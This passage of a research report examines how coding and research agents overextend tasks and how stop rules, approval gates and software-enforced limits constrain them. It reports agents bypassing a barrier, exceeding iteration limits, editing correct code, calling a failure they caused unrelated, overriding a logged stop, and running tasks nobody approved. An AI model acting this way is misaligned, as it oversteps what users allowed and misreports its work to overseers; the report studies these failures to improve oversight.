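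An important limit therefore needs enforcement that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), combining permission rules with purpose-built tools reduced coding agents' boundary violations by up to 52% without making the agents worse at their tasks. A deny rule would similarly protect the query files, but the OpenAI model got around a technical barrier, so the agreement still needs its stop rule.

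## Agents that keep working after the task is done

The CSV agreement tells the agent to stop once both checks pass. This guards against overextension, which is harder to notice than a deleted file because the extra work often looks useful. Two experiments from October 2026 are relevant here. One gave agents no end point, and the other compared a limit written in the prompt with one enforced by software.

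### Ten requests to refactor clean code

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked agents to refactor code, which means changing its structure without changing what it does. They ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Each run had ten turns, and in each turn another model played an inexperienced developer who asked for more refactoring without saying what to change or why.

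The researchers chose code that they expected to be clean already: 50 reference solutions to textbook problems, each between 13 and 229 lines long, and the 10 highest-graded student projects from a collection of coursework. They ran automatic quality checks after every turn. Complexity and other warning signs fell sharply after the first turn, which suggests that the code wasn't quite finished at the start. Later turns brought little improvement and made the classes depend more on each other, so the measurements justify one round of edits but hardly the other nine.

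Only 454 of the 3,000 turns ended without an edit. The table shows results for four of the models on the 50 small programs. The amount of change is the number of lines added, deleted or modified, divided by the length of the original program.

| Model | Average first turn without an edit | Change up to that turn | Change after it | Turns with an edit, among those where the agent seemed to say it was done |
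|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 5 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Near 10 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Never before 10 | 31.0 | None | 16.0% |

The amounts look large partly because the programs are short. Adding 26 lines to a 13-line program counts as 2. On the student projects, which had at least 1,395 lines, the models averaged between 0.47 and 0.88 before the first stop.

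An agent that had stopped could start editing again. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the small programs but changed the most code afterwards. It had more turns left, but that explains only part of the difference, since it changed roughly one program's length of code per remaining turn, while Sonnet 4.6 changed about a third of that. Some edits undid earlier ones. From each program, GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 methods or other code elements that it had added itself.

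The last column is less reliable. Jiang and colleagues used a keyword search to find turns in which the agent claimed to be done, and they tested the search by how well it picked out turns without edits. By their figures, about 167 of the turns it found did contain edits. They counted these turns as search errors in the test but as the agent contradicting itself in the column. Some may be ordinary progress reports, in which the agent changed one method and called the rest fine.

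The researchers varied the model's reasoning effort, the style of the requests and the size of the codebase, and the agents kept editing each time. The agents changed even more before stopping when a simulated expert gave concrete directions, which isn't surprising, since an agent should normally follow such directions. The researchers designed the user as a worst case, and none of the variations told the agent when to stop or that it could decline. The study therefore doesn't show whether a stop rule would have helped.

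### Why meeting the goals doesn't end the work

"Improve this code" has no end state, because an agent can always rename another variable or split another method. The two CSV checks have one, but a list of goals doesn't include an instruction to stop once the agent meets them.

A repeated request also implies that the user wants something more. In 275 of the 454 turns without an edit, the agent sensibly asked for a concrete goal. An automated loop can create the same pressure if it prompts the agent to continue every time the agent stops.

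Even a single request can imply that something needs to change. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues gave agents 200 bug reports for code that already contained the developers' fix. Across five models, the agents still edited the working code in 35% to 65% of tasks, not counting changes to tests and documentation. In a smaller test reported in *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models did so in 60% to 90% of runs.

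Adding a reviewer can prolong the work. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that addressing them all leads to needless code. Some workflows deliberately encourage reviewers to find problems. In BMad Method's *Adversarial Review*, a reviewer who finds none has to analyze the work again or explain why. The workflow audited in the next section had re-reviews that nobody requested.

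Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested how the wording of a review request affects the verdict by asking models whether short programs met their written requirements. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs in one collection when it only had to answer yes or no, but 73.2% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. Asking for an explanation and fix also made both models accept fewer faulty programs. These are old models, and they couldn't run the programs. Running them would have settled many of the doubts.

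False alarms in code review do harm mainly when an agent acts on them. In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue describes an experiment it ran in which a reviewer raised issues with 8 of 15 solutions that already passed every test. Six of the eight issues were requests for more tests. After a second agent addressed the findings, one of the solutions stopped passing. In a similar case, an agent asked to add tests for a color conversion also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. The agent called the failure unrelated.

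### Telling the agent that it may stop

Gloaguen and colleagues came closest to testing a stop rule. In one version of their prompt, the agent had to reproduce the bug first, then fix it or, if there was nothing to fix, leave the code alone. The table compares this version with one that gave the agent only the bug report.

| State of the code and outcome | Sonnet 4.6, report only | Sonnet 4.6, may leave it alone | GPT-5.4 mini, report only | GPT-5.4 mini, may leave it alone |
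|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug already fixed: agent rightly made no change | 65.0% | 80.5% | 60.5% | 88.5% |
| Bug badly or partly fixed: agent wrongly made no change | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
| Bug not fixed: agent fixed it | 72.0% | 72.5% | 60.8% | 65.5% |

Permission to do nothing seems to have made the difference. When the prompt only told agents to reproduce the bug before fixing it, Sonnet 4.6's behavior hardly changed and GPT-5.4 mini left correct code alone less often (47.5%). Increasing reasoning effort had no significant effect.

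Imbue got a similar result with a smaller wording change. Its original prompt told the second agent to fix the issues in the review. When the prompt instead let the agent skip issues it wasn't confident about, Claude Sonnet made fewer changes outside the review's scope and the severe regressions disappeared. Claude Opus, which had fewer problems with the original prompt, behaved much the same with the new one.

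Both results support telling an agent that making no change can be a success. But neither experiment tested a complete stopping rule. For the CSV export, such a rule might read, "When both checks pass and the query files are unchanged, stop. List further ideas in your report, but don't act on them." The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' study had to recognize that someone else had finished the work, whereas the CSV agent has to stop its own work. The rule could be tested directly by adding it to Jiang and colleagues' setup and counting the edits after the first turn. Listing ideas in the report should at least preserve them for the user, who can turn a good one into the next task.

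### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

An agent can also ignore a stop rule. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, had agents translate a large particle physics program from Fortran to C++. In a simple loop, one agent wrote the translations and another reviewed them, for at most five rounds. Within a round, each agent worked in iterations of one call to the model and the tool calls the model requested.

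The researchers built this loop in CodeScribe, their own harness, and again in Claude Code. CodeScribe's software counted the iterations, checked every tool call before running it, and ended the agent's turn at the limit. After several failures in a row, it prompted the agent to report what was blocking it. No CodeScribe agent exceeded its limit. The Claude Code version stated the same kinds of limits in the prompt, and its writing agent often exceeded them, once reaching 67 iterations against a limit of 30.

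This shows that an iteration limit in a prompt doesn't reliably stop an agent, but the extra iterations weren't necessarily wasted. There were 445 files to choose from and no run translated more than 16, so an agent that passed the limit still had useful work to do, unlike one polishing a finished export.

The cost comparison depends on the model. The prices below are list prices.

| Where the limits were | Model | Runs | Files translated per run | Cost per file | Minutes per file |
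|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In code | Opus 5 | 3 | 12 to 15 | $0.95 to $1.07 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| In the prompt | Opus 5 | 2 | 13 and 15 | $1.88 and $1.18 | 6.3 and 4.6 |
| In code | Sonnet 5 | 2 | 3 each | $1.94 and $2.09 | 11.6 and 11.5 |
| In the prompt | Sonnet 5 | 1 | 3 | $1.12 | 7.7 |

With Opus 5, the enforced loop was cheaper and faster in every run. The cheaper of the two prompted runs also had an unplanned advantage, because notes Claude Code had saved from an earlier run helped it avoid some difficult files. With Sonnet 5, the order was reversed. CodeScribe restricted which shell commands the agent could use, and Sonnet 5 spent much of its budget retrying failed commands.

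These differences can't be attributed to the iteration limit alone, because CodeScribe also controlled how the model's input was cached and what the agent could run, and there were only one to three runs of each kind. The figure in the paper's abstract, that the enforced loop cost about a third as much per file, comes from a different comparison, with a workflow in which many agents worked in parallel.

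Developers don't need a research harness to enforce a limit. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, for example, has a maximum number of turns and raises an error when the agent reaches it, according to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving a loop several independent reasons to end:

- a separate check confirms that the goal is met
- the loop reaches a fixed number of steps, typically 20 to 50
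- the loop has used up its budget of tokens, time or money
- the last few steps changed nothing measurable
- the agent meets an error it can't recover from, such as missing credentials

Only the first counts as success. If the agent has stopped making progress, the guide says the loop should save its work and hand over to a person. But an agent that keeps restructuring its own code changes something at every step, so this condition might not catch overextension. A step limit would catch it, but it could also cut off unfinished work.

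In Claude Code, the user can set a completion condition with the command "/goal". According to Anthropic's documentation, a second model reads the conversation each time Claude finishes a turn and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible. If it isn't yet met, Claude goes back to work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* advises adding a cap such as "stop after 5 tries". "/goal" mainly prevents Claude from stopping too early. The loop ends when the condition is met, but the second model doesn't check until Claude finishes its turn, so Claude could pass both CSV checks and keep restructuring the export code within the same turn. To prevent that, a harness would have to run the checks itself after each saved change and end the session when they pass.

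### What it costs to stop at the agreed checks

An agent that stops as soon as its checks pass can leave behind any problem the checks miss. In one of Imbue's tasks, an agent's solution passed 22 of 23 tests that the agent couldn't see. A reviewer noticed the problem, and the solution passed all 23 after the next agent fixed it. An agent with weaker tests of its own might have stopped before that review. The half-fixed bugs in Gloaguen and colleagues' study show the same risk, because agents were more likely to leave broken code alone when they had permission to do nothing. A stop rule without reliable checks could make things worse for a model that already tends to stop too early, as happened in Anthropic's first long coding runs.

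Some of the work agents do after a fix is useful. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. The agents wrote most of their tests after the fix. When the researchers planted small bugs in a sample of the finished programs, those tests caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests had missed. A user who wants such tests can include them in the completion criteria, so that the stop rule doesn't end the run before the agent writes them.

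The same study suggests that stopping sooner wouldn't remove much unneeded code from ordinary bug fixes. To find unneeded code, the researchers removed each block of a change in turn and reran the benchmark's tests. On the shorter of their two benchmarks, an average of 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded by this measure, slightly less than in the developers' own fixes. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code as part of the fix itself and only 11% while revising it. When the researchers tested stopping early, the share of needed code rose only from 70% to 71%. A stop rule for this kind of task would mostly save time and money.

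For open-ended work such as visual design, no set of checks can show that another round won't improve the result. A user could instead have the harness limit the agent to a fixed number of extra rounds and save every version, since the last one isn't always the best, as Anthropic found in its web design experiment.

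## A workflow with approval at every stage: nine audited features

Most of the evidence on written agreements comes from benchmarks and short experiments, which can't show what happens to an agreed scope over weeks of ordinary work. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, published in November 2026, Abdo and Brom examined the records of nine real pieces of work, drawn from seven projects, that they had given to Claude Code. They call each one a "feature", though only four were software. The others were two book revisions, two pieces of research for an article, and the paper itself.

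### Six stages and a file check

The workflow is a set of written instructions that the user installs in a project. Work passes through six stages:

1. Decision record: Claude interviews the user, one question at a time, and records one decision along with the alternatives they rejected.
2. Specification: Claude researches the task and writes acceptance criteria. It must confirm every technical claim in a source it has opened.
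3. Plan: Claude lists the files to change, the likely side effects, and a check for each step.
4. Tasks: Claude splits the plan into small tasks and lists the files that each may change.
5. Execution: agents carry out the tasks in blocks.
6. Archive: Claude files the documents away and proposes lessons for later work.

The user has to approve each document before the next stage begins. A separate reviewer agent, which can only read files, first checks the document against a fixed list of defects for that stage. It rates each defect as blocking, serious or an observation. Claude fixes the blocking defects and passes the rest to the user.

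During execution, the main agent, the orchestrator, gives each task to a new agent, an executor. The executor receives only its task, a fixed paragraph about scope and a list of the files it may change. For the CSV export, the list would include the export code but not the query code. If the executor notices a problem elsewhere, it must write the problem down but not fix it.

After each block, the orchestrator records the size and modification time of every file in the project's output folder and compares them with a list from the start of the round (one stretch of execution). If any file that no completed task declared has changed, the orchestrator must stop and may not undo the change on its own. This check extends the before-and-after comparison of the query files to a whole folder. It doesn't cover files outside that folder or show whether the user wanted the changes inside a declared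 file.

The agents finished 288 of the 581 planned tasks. Of the 293 unfinished tasks, 291 belonged to two book revisions that were still incomplete when the study ended. In the other seven features, the agents finished 225 of 227 tasks. These figures come from the workflow's own task lists, and the study didn't assess the quality of the results.

### Where the undeclared changes came from

The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, and the check stopped the work in four of these cases.

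| Source of the change | Flagged checks | Work stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| File-sync software | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, acting on the authors' requests | 3 | 0 |
| A verification command that rebuilt files its task hadn't listed | 1 | 0 |
| The executor | 1 | 1 |

Most of the flags did not involve an agent exceeding its scope. The sync software left temporary files in one project, and in another it changed the dates on two scripts and restored an old version of a generated file. The executor's one flagged change was also minor. It ran a syntax check without being asked, which left cache files behind, and the authors approved deleting them.

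When the orchestrator had to decide whether to stop, it usually continued. In three cases it recorded a reason and carried on. In another it logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to "yes, continued". The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log. Four minutes later the orchestrator still checked the next block, without having heard from the authors.

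The 11 flags also understate the number of undeclared changes. Abdo and Brom read all 247 entries and found more such changes in checks that the orchestrator had passed. They give examples but no total, because one coder couldn't settle which changes should count. At least three times, the orchestrator made a new starting list partway through, which hid earlier changes from later checks. It didn't save a list for every block, so nobody can rerun the checks.

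The executor generally kept to its files but broke other rules. In one feature it deleted temporary folders without the required confirmation and refactored code that nobody had asked it to change. The check apparently didn't flag the refactoring, perhaps because the task had declared those files. A file list that keeps an agent out of the query code can still let it spend three hours restructuring the export code.

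Writing problems down didn't always help either. During one book revision, the executor noted in four tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. The orchestrator copied each note into the log, but nobody acted until the authors noticed the problem while reading the chapter. The nine features produced 430 such notes, more than most users would read.

None of this shows that the controls prevented anything, because Abdo and Brom had no comparison group without them. The executor might have kept to its files anyway, as Claude Code mostly did without a scope statement in Qu and colleagues' pilot. Abdo and Brom also designed the workflow, were its only users and supplied every case. Claude Code did the analysis under their direction, using logs it had written itself. The study is better evidence of where controls failed, because a single documented breach shows that an agent can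 break a rule.

### What the reviewer found in draft criteria

The surviving reviewer reports cover 20 documents from four projects. The reviewer found at least one blocking defect in 15 of these documents on first review, including all four specifications and all four task lists. The table shows the defects the reviewer cited most often in its 75 blocking findings. A single finding could cite several defects.

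| Defect | Stage | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Technical claim without proof | Specification | 15 |
| Subjective acceptance criterion | Specification | 11 |
| Check that can't be run as written | Tasks | 9 |
| Earlier decision that the specification doesn't cover | Specification | 8 |
| Two decisions in one record | Decision record | 7 |
| Specification that makes a decision of its own | Specification | 6 |

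Subjective criteria and unusable checks contribute most to premature completion. If the CSV agreement said that the exported file should "look clean", the agent could declare that criterion met at any point. A check that opens the file in a spreadsheet program would be useless on a server that doesn't have one. Either problem takes a minute to correct in a draft, but an agent that discovers it overnight has to guess or wait.

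However, nobody verified that the reported defects were real. The reviewer listed defects in 106 of its 111 reports, although its instructions describe finding none as the expected result most of the time. The drafts may have been poor, or the reviewer may have looked too hard for faults, as other reviewing agents do.

The orchestrator also requested far more reviews than the instructions called for. In the three projects with transcripts, these extra reviews used 75.3% of the reviewer's tokens. After the authors told the orchestrator to "carry on with the adjustments and checks", it had three documents reviewed six or seven times each within two hours. Some of the extra reviews may have been worthwhile, since six of the thirty that followed a report with no blocking defects found a blocking defect in the revised document. Abdo and Brom suggest showing the user the cost and letting them decide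 whether to review again.

### Four tasks that nobody approved

The clearest failure of an approval gate came in one of the book revisions. The orchestrator asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. They replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." This didn't answer the question, but the orchestrator treated the reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved task list.

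The reviewer reported as a serious defect that the authors had never agreed to the extra tasks, and that one of them required the executor to make a choice of its own. Under the workflow's rules, the orchestrator should have passed this finding to the authors. Instead, it edited the tasks and sent them to executors within two minutes. When the authors saw the new figures, they objected and ordered the orchestrator to restore the old ones.

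The file check later flagged the restoration but not the replacement, probably because the added tasks declared the files they would change, while the restoration took place outside any task. The check compares the agents' work with the task list, so it offers little protection if the orchestrator can extend the list. The orchestrator could have avoided the problem by showing the authors the four tasks and asking for a yes or no.

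### Instructions and controls the agent can't edit

Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, distinguishes three ways of enforcing rules on a coding agent:

- Persuasion: the rules are instructions, which the model may ignore.
- Front-loaded structure: the agent works from a careful specification and plan, but the tool largely trusts it to follow them.
- Controls the agent can't edit: a program enforces the rules, for example by refusing to start the next step until a person approves.

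Abdo and Brom classify nearly all of their workflow as persuasion. The main exception is the reviewer's read-only access, which Claude Code enforces. Even the approvals rely on the agent's cooperation, because the user approves a document in conversation and the agent then updates the document's status. An agent that misunderstands the user can therefore record an approval the user never gave.

Dhruv and colleagues kept the approvals in a file that only people were supposed to edit. A script blocked the opening of a new group of files for translation while three finished groups were waiting for approval or a waiting group contained a failed file. CodeScribe enforced the ban on editing the approvals, but the Claude Code version only stated it in the prompt.

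A software approval gate also needs to establish who is approving. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve code changes. In 71 of 263 cases, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account.

In Hartman's framework, Consort, the orchestrator is an ordinary program that locks the approved tests and records a success only when they pass against a copy of a real database. This addresses premature completion more directly than instructing an agent to be honest. However, Hartman offers no experimental evidence that it produces better code, and presents that claim as a hypothesis for a later experiment, in which Hartman would be comparing their own product with its competitors.

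Enforcement could also have made Abdo and Brom's file check more disruptive, because a program that stopped at every undeclared change would have halted the work each time the sync software touched a file. Abdo and Brom suggest comparing file contents instead of dates and declaring known outside programs in advance, but they haven't tested either idea.

### A frozen specification without code review

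*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a larger task with much less human approval. The agent worked on Abenhaïm's own coding tool, which had about 718,000 lines of code. Closing a panel in the tool used to end the AI request running inside it. The agent had to keep the request running and restore the display when the user reopened the panel. No existing test covered this behavior.

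The agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a specification and compared it with the code 14 times, making about 85 corrections. Meanwhile, the number of files in scope grew from 110 to 160. Abenhaïm froze the specification after the agent found nothing to correct in the last pass. The agent then wrote the code, compared it with the specification 17 times and made another 116 corrections. The rule was to stop after two passes in a row without a finding.

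The whole operation took three days and cost $2,430. Abenhaïm didn't review the code, but reports no bugs in the first manual run or in about thirty later sessions.

The frozen specification gave the agent a fixed target, and the stop rule defined when checking would end. Two clean passes are still limited evidence that no faults remain, because the agent produced the fault counts itself and they didn't fall steadily. The fifth verification pass found only two faults, but the next three found 28. The fifteenth found ten, and the last two found none.

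The finished change touched 189 files, 29 more than the frozen specification had in scope. Abenhaïm attributes the difference to files the agent touched while implementing and verifying the change, but doesn't show that each was necessary. Under Abdo and Brom's rule, the work should have stopped when the agent changed files that no task had declared. In Abenhaïm's workflow, the list of files was a forecast and didn't limit what the agent could change.

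The agent also had to settle questions that the request left open, such as what to load first when a user reopens a panel while new text is still arriving. In an online discussion of *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, a reader asked how Abenhaïm knew the agent had chosen correctly. Abenhaïm, who had only skimmed the 55-page specification, answered, "I don't." An approval gate wouldn't have helped much if the person giving approval couldn't judge such choices.

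Like the nine-feature audit, this case has no comparison group, and the person who reported it built the tool. Abenhaïm's company also distributes the agent. The result shows that an agent can complete a large change this way, but not how often it would succeed or whether a shorter specification would have worked as well.

### Changes requested after approval

A user may have good reasons to change the scope after approving it. Abdo and Brom's workflow had no procedure for changing it during a round, so the file check treated the authors' requests like any other undeclared change. Some orchestrators improvised by adding numbered amendments to the task list for the authors to approve, but the authors also made requests that bypassed the list. One book's specification allowed changes to the text only through tasks, yet the authors edited a chapter online while an agent was working on it.

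Asking better questions at the start would prevent some late requests, but not all. Feng and colleagues classified 85 of the 147 later groups of requirements in FeatureLoop as depending on information or discoveries that weren't available earlier.

Agents also often fail when something changes partway through a task. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) paused agents during programming tasks and continued each run twice from the same saved state, once unchanged and once with a change such as a colleague's edit or a revised goal. All 17 systems did worse with the change, and GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67.35% to 24.79%. The researchers chose changes that could make an otherwise successful run fail, and the changed runs often had to meet additional requirements, so the drop doesn't measure how agents handle a typical late request.

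Scores depended heavily on the kind of change. The researchers' main score mostly counts cases in which an agent succeeded both with and without the change. Kimi K3 scored 63.5% when the user had edited the code. When the change revealed a new constraint or fact, the best system scored 16.2% and 13 of the 17 systems scored zero. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a programming interface that a colleague had added during the task. All 39 original tests still passed because none of them checked the new interface.

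Stopping the agent to revise the agreement and its tests is therefore probably safer than adding a requirement to a running task. Consort takes this approach by freezing the specification for one increment of work and letting a person change the plan before the next. Abdo and Brom propose a smaller step, in which the user approves an amendment and the file check then treats it as an expected change, but they haven't tested this.

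*Claim Plane* (2026) coordinates several coding agents working in parallel and can leave some room for the scope to grow. In one version, the plan lists the changes an agent has committed to separately from those it might need. The software checks for conflicts again before allowing a change from the second list. It blocks any change that isn't on either list, so it still needs a procedure for approving legitimate additions.

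For the CSV export, the manager could list the export button's layout as a possible change and leave the query code off both lists. If the agent then found it couldn't pass the checks without editing the query code, it would have to ask. Its request should name the files and the proposed edits, so that the agent can't take a vague reply as permission to rewrite everything.

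## Research agents: agreeing on a question and a plan

Completion is hard to define for deep research agents, which search the web, read what they find and write a report with citations. A manager can check a CSV export by opening the file, but a literature review that misses an important study looks as complete as one that includes it. Abdo and Brom's workflow included two pieces of research for an article, but its file check could only show which files had changed, not what the research had missed.

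*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how much a clear end point matters. In WebGames, a set of browser tasks, the page displays a password when the agent succeeds, and the agent keeps going until it unlocks it. GAIA, a set of questions that may require web searches, files or calculations, gives no such signal, so the agent has to decide for itself when to stop. Most research reports also lack the single correct answer that each GAIA question has.

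An agent's findings can also be a good reason to change the question. Someone who asks whether a drug causes headaches would want to hear about any evidence of liver damage the agent found. But an agent that pursues every interesting lead may never finish, or may produce a long report that hardly mentions headaches.

### What two products let the user settle

In ChatGPT, the user describes the outcome they need and can choose websites and files for the agent to use. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may then ask clarifying questions, and it proposes a plan that the user can edit before the research begins. The user can also interrupt the research to change its focus or sources.

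Developers who use OpenAI's deep research models directly have to add clarifying questions themselves. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, warns that these models start from whatever prompt they receive and won't ask for missing information. It suggests having a smaller model question the user or expand the request into a detailed prompt. The sample instructions tell the smaller model not to invent preferences and to mark as open any essential detail the user left out. A developer could show the user these open points, since the research agent will otherwise settle them without the user.

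Google's Gemini app drafts a plan, and the user can click "Edit plan" or "Start research", according to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*. Plan review is off by default in the developer version. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* explains that a developer who turns it on receives a plan instead of a report and can refine the plan over several messages, for example by asking for less history and more comparison with competitors.

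| What to settle | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Clarifying questions, editable plan | Editable plan |
| Sources | Chosen websites, uploaded files, connected apps | Google Search, uploaded files, connected services such as Gmail |
| Exclusions | Stated in the prompt or plan; the user can also block all unlisted websites | Stated in the prompt or plan; the user can also turn off Google Search |
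| Length of the report | Stated in the prompt or plan | Stated in the prompt or plan |
| Amount of searching | Left to the agent, though developers can set a maximum | Left to the agent |

Neither company documents a setting that enforces length, so a length in the prompt is only a request. Google estimates that its standard agent might make about 80 searches for a typical question, at a cost of $1 to $3, while the more thorough version might make up to 160 and cost $3 to $7. OpenAI lets developers limit total tool calls and describes this as the main way to control cost and time.

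Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research* advises users not to overthink their first prompt, because they can still change the plan. That works if users notice what the plan leaves out, but people often failed to do this in He and colleagues' experiment with everyday tasks. A step such as "review the clinical trials" looks complete but doesn't specify which trials count or how many the agent will read.

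### Planning together in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft. Its agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then shows the user a plan to edit and accept. While working, the agent can ask for help when stuck, and the user can interrupt or take over the browser.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 GAIA questions. A typical question is what check digit an ID number from a plant database would have if it were an ISBN, the number that identifies a book. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a model without tools simulated the user. In one setup, the simulated user was o4-mini, which is stronger than GPT-4o. In the other, it was GPT-4o with extra information about each question, including a human-written plan for solving it. The researchers instructed this second user to guide the agent without revealing the answer.

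| Condition | Correct answers | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None |
| Stronger model as user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| User with extra information | 51.9% | 10% |

Both users commented on the plan, helped on request, and supplied an answer if the agent didn't give one, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of planning together. Help on request can explain at most 4.3 of the 12.3 points gained with the stronger model, and at most 10 of the 21.6 points gained with the informed user. The rest came from better plans, the users' own answers, or ordinary variation between runs. The informed user supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions, so planning may have contributed very little.

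The informed user also had a worked solution, which someone starting a literature review doesn't have. In up to 6% of tasks, the informed user revealed the answer despite its instructions. These results support involving a knowledgeable person, but they are weak evidence for agreeing on a plan and then leaving the agent to work alone.

The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Participants often edited plans to add personal preferences, and many wanted to change the plan again during the work because they couldn't anticipate every choice. Four were disappointed that the agent collected only the options visible without scrolling. One noticed that the agent had returned five of six tuna recipes but considered this "probably good enough". An agreed criterion such as "every recipe on the page" would have made the omission a clear failure, although the user would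 still have had to count the recipes.

### Reports with and without clarifying questions

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *IDRBench*, compared full research reports that models wrote with and without asking the user questions. They took 100 detailed research requests, each paired with an existing report, and had a language model shorten the requests by 10% to 90%. Seven models then researched each shortened request twice, once alone and once with the option to ask questions. The models could ask once while planning, three times during the research and once before writing.

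GPT-5.1 played the user and answered from the existing report, with instructions to give only general guidance. The researchers scored each new report by its similarity to the existing one and by how well it covered the points in the original detailed request. The average score rose from 69.2 to 75.6 out of 100, a gain of 6.39 points (95% confidence interval 5.09 to 7.82). Scores rose in 74.4% of the 700 comparisons and fell in 19.9%. The interval doesn't account for variation between repeated runs, so some of the changes in both directions may be chance.

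Unlike the Magentic-UI test, this study separated questions by stage, using 30 of the tasks and two of the models.

| When the agent asked questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| During the research | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Before writing | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At all three stages | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Asking while planning helped more than asking at any other single stage, even though the agent could ask three times during the research. It produced about nine tenths of the full gain for Llama but less than half for Gemini, so later questions also mattered for Gemini. In SWE-Clar, by contrast, agents that asked questions while coding did worse than agents that asked everything first. Later questions may help more in research because the sources reveal choices that nobody could see at the start. But the studies used different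 models and scores, and the SWE-Clar agents that asked while coding had no separate round of questions at the start.

The main weakness of IDRBench is that the simulated user had read the report used as the scoring target, so the user's answers steered the agent toward that report. The answers contained little of the report's wording, and GPT-5.5 classified 97.91% of them as preferences rather than facts, so the agents weren't simply copying. The experiment shows that questions make a report more like the one this user had in mind, but it doesn't show that they make it more accurate, because the scores don't measure factual or citation errors.

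When two people answered the questions for 10 tasks with Gemini, the average score rose from 71.3 to 76.8, compared with 78.4 for the simulated user. That is encouraging, but the sample is very small. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) also found that better clarifying questions correlated with better reports, but a more capable system probably produces both anyway.

The questions also raised the average cost of a report, from $0.99 to $2.22 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only from $0.47 to $0.59 with GPT-5.1.

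### Whether the scores detect irrelevant or missing material

IDRBench counts irrelevant breadth only indirectly. Part of its score is an F1 score, which combines recall, the share of the target report that has a close match in the new one, with precision, the share of the new report that has a close match in the target:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the target has 40 paragraphs and the agent writes 50, of which 30 match 30 in the target. Recall is 75%, precision is 60%, and F1 is about 67%. If the agent adds 30 paragraphs on side issues, precision falls to 37.5% and F1 to 50%. However, adding 30 useful paragraphs that the target lacks would lower the score just as much. Another part of the score rates coverage of the requested points and doesn't penalize extra material.

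The benchmark doesn't measure early stopping. An agent that stops too soon will probably have low recall, but so will one that searches for hours in the wrong places.

Other benchmarks score reports with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that people or models write beforehand. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) uses only criteria that people wrote and reviewed. Its 101 requests have 2,593 criteria, about 26 each, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). Some criteria have negative weights, so a report loses points if it matches them. According to *Dr.Credit* (2026), the score is the total weight of all matched criteria divided by the total of the positive weights. If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and a fourth is worth −2, a report that matches the first two and the negative one scores (5 + 3 − 2) / 10, or 60%. A negative criterion could penalize a report for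 including irrelevant material, but only if somebody anticipated that material.

DeepResearch Bench, the source of IDRBench's requests, uses a language model to set the weights for each task and scores reports alongside a reference report. According to *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), its comprehensiveness measure rewards a report for covering the key areas without leaving out important parts. Another measures how closely the report follows the topic, which may catch some digressions. *ResearchRubrics* criticizes this benchmark for relying on rubrics and reference reports written by language models, which may be weak in specialized fields.

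In these benchmarks, a missing point lowers the score, but the score doesn't show whether the agent stopped early, searched badly, or found the point and left it out. The LongCat evaluation gave the agent only the original request and used the rubrics only for scoring, so its results can't show whether agreeing on the criteria first would have improved the reports. One way to test that would be to show the agent half of each rubric and score the other half separately.

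Rubrics may still help users who don't know what a complete report should contain. *RubricAtlas* (2026) collects the analyses that recur in expert reports of the same type and lists those missing from an agent's report. A user could make a similar list of recurring analyses from two or three good reports before starting a run.

### A drug question written like a review protocol

Medical researchers have long had a way to define completion without a test suite. Before starting a systematic review, which gathers and assesses the studies on one question, they normally write a protocol that sets out the question, where they will search and which studies they will include. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to exclude a study because its result is inconvenient.

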